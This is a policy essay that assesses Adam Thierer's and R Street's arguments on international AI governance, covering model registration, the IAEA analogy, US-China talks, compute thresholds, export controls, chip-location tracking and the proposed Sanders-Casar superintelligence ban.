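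Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist then at the University of Toronto, proposed a milder form of oversight at Brookings. Developers would have to register their largest models with a national agency before anyone could sell or use them, much as companies must register before doing business. They would disclose each model's training data, size, known capabilities and test history. "You can't regulate what you can't see," she argued. The agency could later withdraw registration from a developer that, for example, supplied a forbidden foreign state. She expected licensing to follow eventually but agreed with Thierer that it was too early to impose it.

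Thierer began his remarks by warning of an "all-out war on computation", but he also said he was "all right with certain types of registration". Asked about transparency, he raised concerns about trade secrets and security but supported some disclosure. The two held fairly similar views on this point. A national register needs no treaty, and it would give governments records to show one another if they ever negotiated one.

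### The IAEA as a "quango"

Thierer opposes a worldwide authority with binding control over AI development, but he does not reject every international body. He writes that a body modeled on the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) "could help craft or even enforce voluntary best practices". He suggests that it might run a self-regulatory system of audits and award seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. He leaves open how it would form, who would belong and who would pay.

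He also accepts some binding precautionary limits on killer robots. They are physical objects that governments can track, unlike computer code, and the harm they threaten is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. He is cautious even about these limits, because a robotic exoskeleton that strengthens a soldier could also help a paralysed person walk. He mentions the argument that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by striking more precisely, and the reply that cheap robotic armies would make wars easier to start.

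Thierer wrongly calls the IAEA and ICAO quangos, which he defines as nongovernmental organisations with a more formal role in governing a field. Both are intergovernmental. States founded the IAEA by treaty, and a board of 35 member states oversees it. Its safeguards agreements legally bind the countries that sign them. A 1944 treaty established ICAO, and governments must notify it when they depart from one of its standards.

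Calling the IAEA a quango makes two very different proposals look alike. Altman wanted a body like the IAEA because the IAEA conducts inspections. Thierer's version would certify those who volunteer, which makes it closer to the International Organization for Standardization, whose standards are voluntary. The label also hides the fact that more than 180 countries have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which is awkward for anyone who thinks binding international oversight cannot work.

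Thierer could make a better argument from the correct description. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that promised not to build any. An AI regulator would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. The closest precedents are the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and New START was the last one in force.

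### Dialogue, soft law and small coalitions

Thierer's own plan starts with constant communication. He admits that this sounds clichéd, but points to the "red telephone" (actually a teletype machine) that linked the White House and the Kremlin during the Cold War. He hopes that regular talks will build trust, let governments step back from a crisis and gradually produce shared norms. The precedent is a good one, but it does not favour talk over treaties, because the superpowers agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August.

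Thierer also wants professional bodies to write safety standards, with committees to coordinate their work. His model is the internet, where volunteers in groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force agree on technical standards by "rough consensus" and keep revising them. That works partly because a network that ignores the standards cannot exchange data with the others. AI safety standards have no such built-in penalty, because a model runs just as well if its developer skipped the safety tests. Customers or insurers might supply a penalty by refusing to deal with uncertified developers, and Thierer suggests that multinational firms could enforce norms through their supply chains, but a military laboratory has no such customers.

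Thierer would have small coalitions fill the gaps where larger bodies fail. He names the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and Digital Nations, a group of ten governments that he concedes may be too small to have much effect. Neither includes China, so neither can do much about the rivalry that he says makes restraint impossible. At a wider meeting at The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a call for responsible military AI. To win that support, the drafters warned against adopting AI either too early or too late, which left each government free to do as it liked.

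### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Thierer predicted that governments would talk about AI but refuse binding limits, and for the most part they have. In September 2025 the UN launched a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it said would bring effective governance "a step closer to reality", in a statement quoted in Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*. That same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI, and that most lack the means to constrain states or companies.

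China has also been building its own coalitions. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw that summer's meetings as a sign that the United States and China were moving further apart.

Yet after a three-day summit in Washington that September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This arrangement closely resembles Thierer's red telephone. It doesn't limit what either side may build, but it could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

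Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI there while Xi called for human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed on one limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, although Washington had tightened its chip restrictions that week.

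If both sides keep to the agreement, Thierer's first claim is too sweeping, since two rivals will have given up a military option. But Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. It also partly repeats a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An inspector would struggle to verify either promise, because a weapon that needs human approval to fire and one that does not may differ only in their software.

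Thierer was also mainly wrong about where the obstacle lay. At Brookings he doubted that China would be "an honest player" at the table or that Vladimir Putin would bargain, but in 2025 and 2026 the most public refusal came from Washington, for reasons much like R Street's own. China's calls for human control do not prove that it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. China risks little by making these calls while the United States rules out a binding regime, and nobody can tell whether it is sincere until someone offers such a regime.

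Britain has a more modest plan. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would go beyond anything Trump and Xi have announced, if inspectors could enter the laboratories and publish what they found. The G20 cannot make its members comply, so a government could ignore findings it disliked unless the compact led to a treaty or national laws.

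## Computing power and competition with China: evidence from chips and Chinese models

Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI training only if governments can find and count the computers used for it. In R Street's study 291, Thierer doubted that governments could, because advanced AI depends on code, whose "quicksilver nature" complicates any attempt to control it. He quoted John Villasenor of Brookings, who argued that data and computing power are easy to obtain and have an almost endless list of lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few uses.

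The United States, like Britain, was spending to expand its computing power. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, and federal agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research that fiscal year, about three times the 2018 figure. Thierer added that these figures covered only publicly disclosed spending, since outsiders don't know what governments spend in secret.

Some companies asked for controls themselves. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that governments license the most capable models and the data centres behind them. In a reply, *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control* (2023), Thierer warned that licensing would give a new regulator power over computing itself and could favour large companies over open-source developers.

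### Can governments count compute?

Thierer was right about the demand for computing power. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Thielman cite a projected AI build-out of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. But that sum is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim that material costs would not constrain technologies that lack a physical form. He also wrote, citing a 2016 article, that people could do AI research at home on consumer hardware. That is still true of small models, but the leading companies train theirs in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city.

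Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and their power and cooling equipment is hard to hide. Governments can count the chips, and can block sales because few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

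A narrower version of Villasenor's point still holds. A data centre can train a model one week and run one for customers the next, so an inspector who has counted the chips still has to find out what they are being used for.

R Street's own recent work also suggests that compute is easy enough to locate. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the November elections, Thierer expects state and local moratoriums on data centres to become more onerous. A county can block a data centre because it is a large building that needs a permit.

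### A fixed threshold goes out of date

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for compute limits than the intangibility of code. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose that training a model able to help design a dangerous virus takes 10^26 operations today. At that rate of decline, the compute needed would drop below 10^25, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in a little over 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

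After that, a developer could train the same dangerous model without crossing the EU's threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the model would fall below it almost at once. To continue covering the model, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, and would also cover many more harmless models.

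This is a strong argument against writing one number into a law and never updating it, but a much weaker one against governing compute. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. Efficiency gains also help everyone, so a company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can still train a better model or run more experiments to find the next gain. A 15-month delay is also useful if governments use it to prepare, for example by getting laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

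### DeepSeek and the plan to outrun China

In June 2024 Thierer told Congress that America was lucky to have its AI companies firmly in the lead. Seven months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). R1 competed with the best American models at what looked like a fraction of the cost. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Alibaba and Tencent soon released strong models of their own.

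In April 2025, Thierer (2025) told a House science subcommittee that his "worst fears came true", in a section of his testimony headed "China Has Caught Up". He was more cautious when members questioned him. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he said that nobody could verify DeepSeek's cost figures from public data. Asked whether China had already passed the United States, he said only that the gap had closed rapidly.

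He worries about censorship as well as economics and defence. R1 censors topics that the Communist Party dislikes, and cheap Chinese systems could spread such controls around the world. He compares this with the Cold War, when American films and music spread American values while Soviet censorship stayed mostly within the Soviet bloc. His "nightmare scenario" is that the United States cedes AI to China and Chinese models become the global standard.

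Thierer wants America to respond by moving faster. He proposes an eight-point agenda, citing the comments he filed in March on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It includes open-source AI, competitive energy markets and a national framework to replace state AI laws. He also wants America to keep its Chinese students, as it once welcomed Soviet scientists. That position put him at odds with many Republicans, as did his call for conservatives to stop threatening to break up large technology companies.

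He sees a small role for export controls. He accepts that they will keep "some computational hurdles" in China's way, at least in the short term, but argues that they cannot hold China back completely and may push it to make better chips of its own.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The company reported training R1's base model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first American controls. The United States did not ban sales of that chip to China until October 2023, so R1 mainly shows what a good team could do with chips the controls allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo and had never been money.

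China's progress also poses a problem for Thierer's case for light regulation. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, which is much closer to "mother, may I" than anything in American law. If China caught up despite this rule, prior approval cannot be as crippling as Thierer suggests, even if, as he could reply, China would have done better without the rule or state support made up for it.

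### How far behind are Chinese models?

By July 2026, R Street was more worried about American restrictions than about Chinese progress. In the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Dalton wrote that the Commerce Department shut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June because of concerns about cyberattacks. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Dalton put within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost.

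Dalton argues that openness is an engineering choice that doesn't belong to any country. America's software industry grew by using open code, and the open-source Linux system runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. He judges any restriction by whether it controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. He applies this test to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. He says the capability had spread beyond them within weeks.

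The comparison with Linux is limited because programmers can read open code, find a bug and send everyone a fix, but nobody can read a model's parameters in the same way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also points out that developers lose control of the parameters once they publish them. A few weeks may also have been useful, since Anthropic aimed to give defenders a head start.

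Dalton's gap of one percentage point is very small, but such comparisons can leave out models that companies keep private or share with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. China may therefore be farther behind the frontier than that.

China may already be ahead in open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI. A company in Nairobi or Jakarta that wants to adapt a model and run it on its own machines will often start with a Chinese one.

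China got so close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* treats Chinese laboratories' distillation campaigns as a serious problem but finds that they do not fully explain China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

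The balance between copying and invention matters for policy. A company that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the models it copies, and American developers could slow it by policing who uses their systems. If Chinese researchers are mostly making their own discoveries, such policing will achieve less, and Thierer's advice to attract them to America looks better. The Brookings evidence points somewhat towards invention, since Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

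### What export controls can do

Dalton set out R Street's fullest objection to export controls in October, in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade—Part 1* (2026). He argues that each control creates a problem that Congress then tries to solve with another control. The Biden administration's chip rules left four such problems, each with a bill to match:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
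|---|---|
| Smugglers take chips to China | The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips |
| Chinese firms rent chips through the cloud | The Remote Access Security Act would extend controls to cloud computing |
| Allied firms sell China chip-making equipment | The MATCH Act would press allies to follow American rules |
| The president changes the rules alone | The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress oversight of export licences |

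Three of the four (all but the one on remote access) were in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Dalton reasonably complains that they will get little scrutiny there.

He also says that the controls hurt American companies while their benefits are "seemingly impossible to quantify". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, attempts to quantify them by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if China's own chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows quickly. Under a more transactional policy that let Chinese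 firms rent chips from American cloud companies, the 2030 lead would be 5 times with slow growth in Chinese production and 3 times with fast growth.

Strict controls give America a larger lead in both cases if American policy doesn't affect how fast China's chip industry grows, but R Street expects policy to affect that growth. If strict controls pushed China into the fast case and a softer policy kept it in the slow one, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give America a larger lead in the years before.

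At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with half a rival's compute can match it in under five months by waiting for methods to become twice as efficient. This is only a rough guide, since companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department closed a loophole in November that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Those developers' next releases should provide a better test of how much that access mattered.

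Some people expect AI systems to design their own successors soon, and the Rhodium analysts say the whole debate divides over this expectation. If that process gives the leader a decisive advantage, a five-month lead could decide the contest. If its effects are gradual, Thierer's worry about helping China build its own chip industry carries more weight.

Other Washington think tanks on the right disagree with R Street here. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* for the American Enterprise Institute, say that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls are important to preserving America's advantages. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, is closer to Thierer. He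 thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead. Unlike Thierer, who has little regard for industrial policy, he would pair controls with sustained investment in American innovation.

### Tracking the chips

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Dalton's second essay for the R Street Institute, looks at how the Chip Security Act might work. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

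The keys sit in a sealed part of the chip that protects data even from the computer's own operating system. Dalton argues that connecting this part to a tracking network would give hackers a way in. The network's 39 to 500 servers would also be targets. Smugglers could interfere with the timing, or put their chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous.

The security objection is serious because banks and hospitals rely on the same chips. The timing trick is more limited because smugglers can delay a signal to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot appear to be right next to a server in Singapore.

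Dalton accepts that such a network is feasible but disputes that it is worth the risk. This position differs greatly from the 2023 argument that code is too elusive to control. If American officials can locate chips to enforce export controls, inspectors could use the same method to check compliance with a treaty, though the chips' owners would have to cooperate.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

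Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

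Thierer and Thielman call this authoritarian. They describe the bill as "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation" and say it would damage American competitiveness and national security. On foreign agreements, they warn that it might imply restrictions on countries that keep developing AI outside an international framework. They also think it contradicts Sanders's proposals from the summer, which would have used AI companies' profits to pay for public programmes.

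The sponsors' summary sets no limit on compute. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This wording helps R Street's case because it could cover models companies already sell. The pause would also begin at home without waiting for China to agree, which is the kind of one-sided restraint Thierer has warned about since 2023.

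The charge of contradiction is weaker, because a government could ban one kind of AI and tax the profits from the rest, much as it bans some drugs and taxes the companies that sell others.

Someone can oppose the bill without agreeing with R Street. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says the bill goes too far and objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. But he wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary.

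After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Thierer predicted more investigations and subpoenas than comprehensive AI laws. He expects states to regulate AI instead, and says the fate of open-source AI "hangs in the balance" as their rules multiply. In the same article, Thielman criticises federal bans on foreign routers and drones as costly and poorly matched to any security threat. R Street evidently does not accept every policy whose supporters cite a foreign rival.

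### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety. Its rival sees it hurrying and hurries too, and each takes the other's haste as proof that the race is real.

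A milder complaint is that people use the race to sell policies they already wanted. Khawam told a reporter, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that "the competition itself is real" but that politicians use it to "unlock" other measures, such as overriding state laws, which they should defend on their merits. This fits R Street to some extent. Thierer was arguing for permissionless innovation in 2014, long before DeepSeek drew attention in Washington, and much of his plan to beat China is the same programme. His argument can still be correct, and his support for Chinese students was not a convenient position in 2025.

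Thierer's second DeepSeek essay comes closest to a reply. He argues that China and Russia have no plans to stop, so safety treaties would constrain Western countries while China raced ahead and misled everyone about its intentions. As evidence, he notes that China had recently refused to endorse even a non-binding document on military AI.

That is a good answer to anyone who wants America to slow down alone, but it does not address Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that China's plans depend partly on what it sees America doing. According to the Rhodium analysts, Anthropic and its allies, who want tighter export controls, think the United States could pace its own AI development if controls slowed China at the same time. Thierer distrusts treaties and expects little from controls, so he has no comparable way to make a slowdown safe if the technology turns out to need one.
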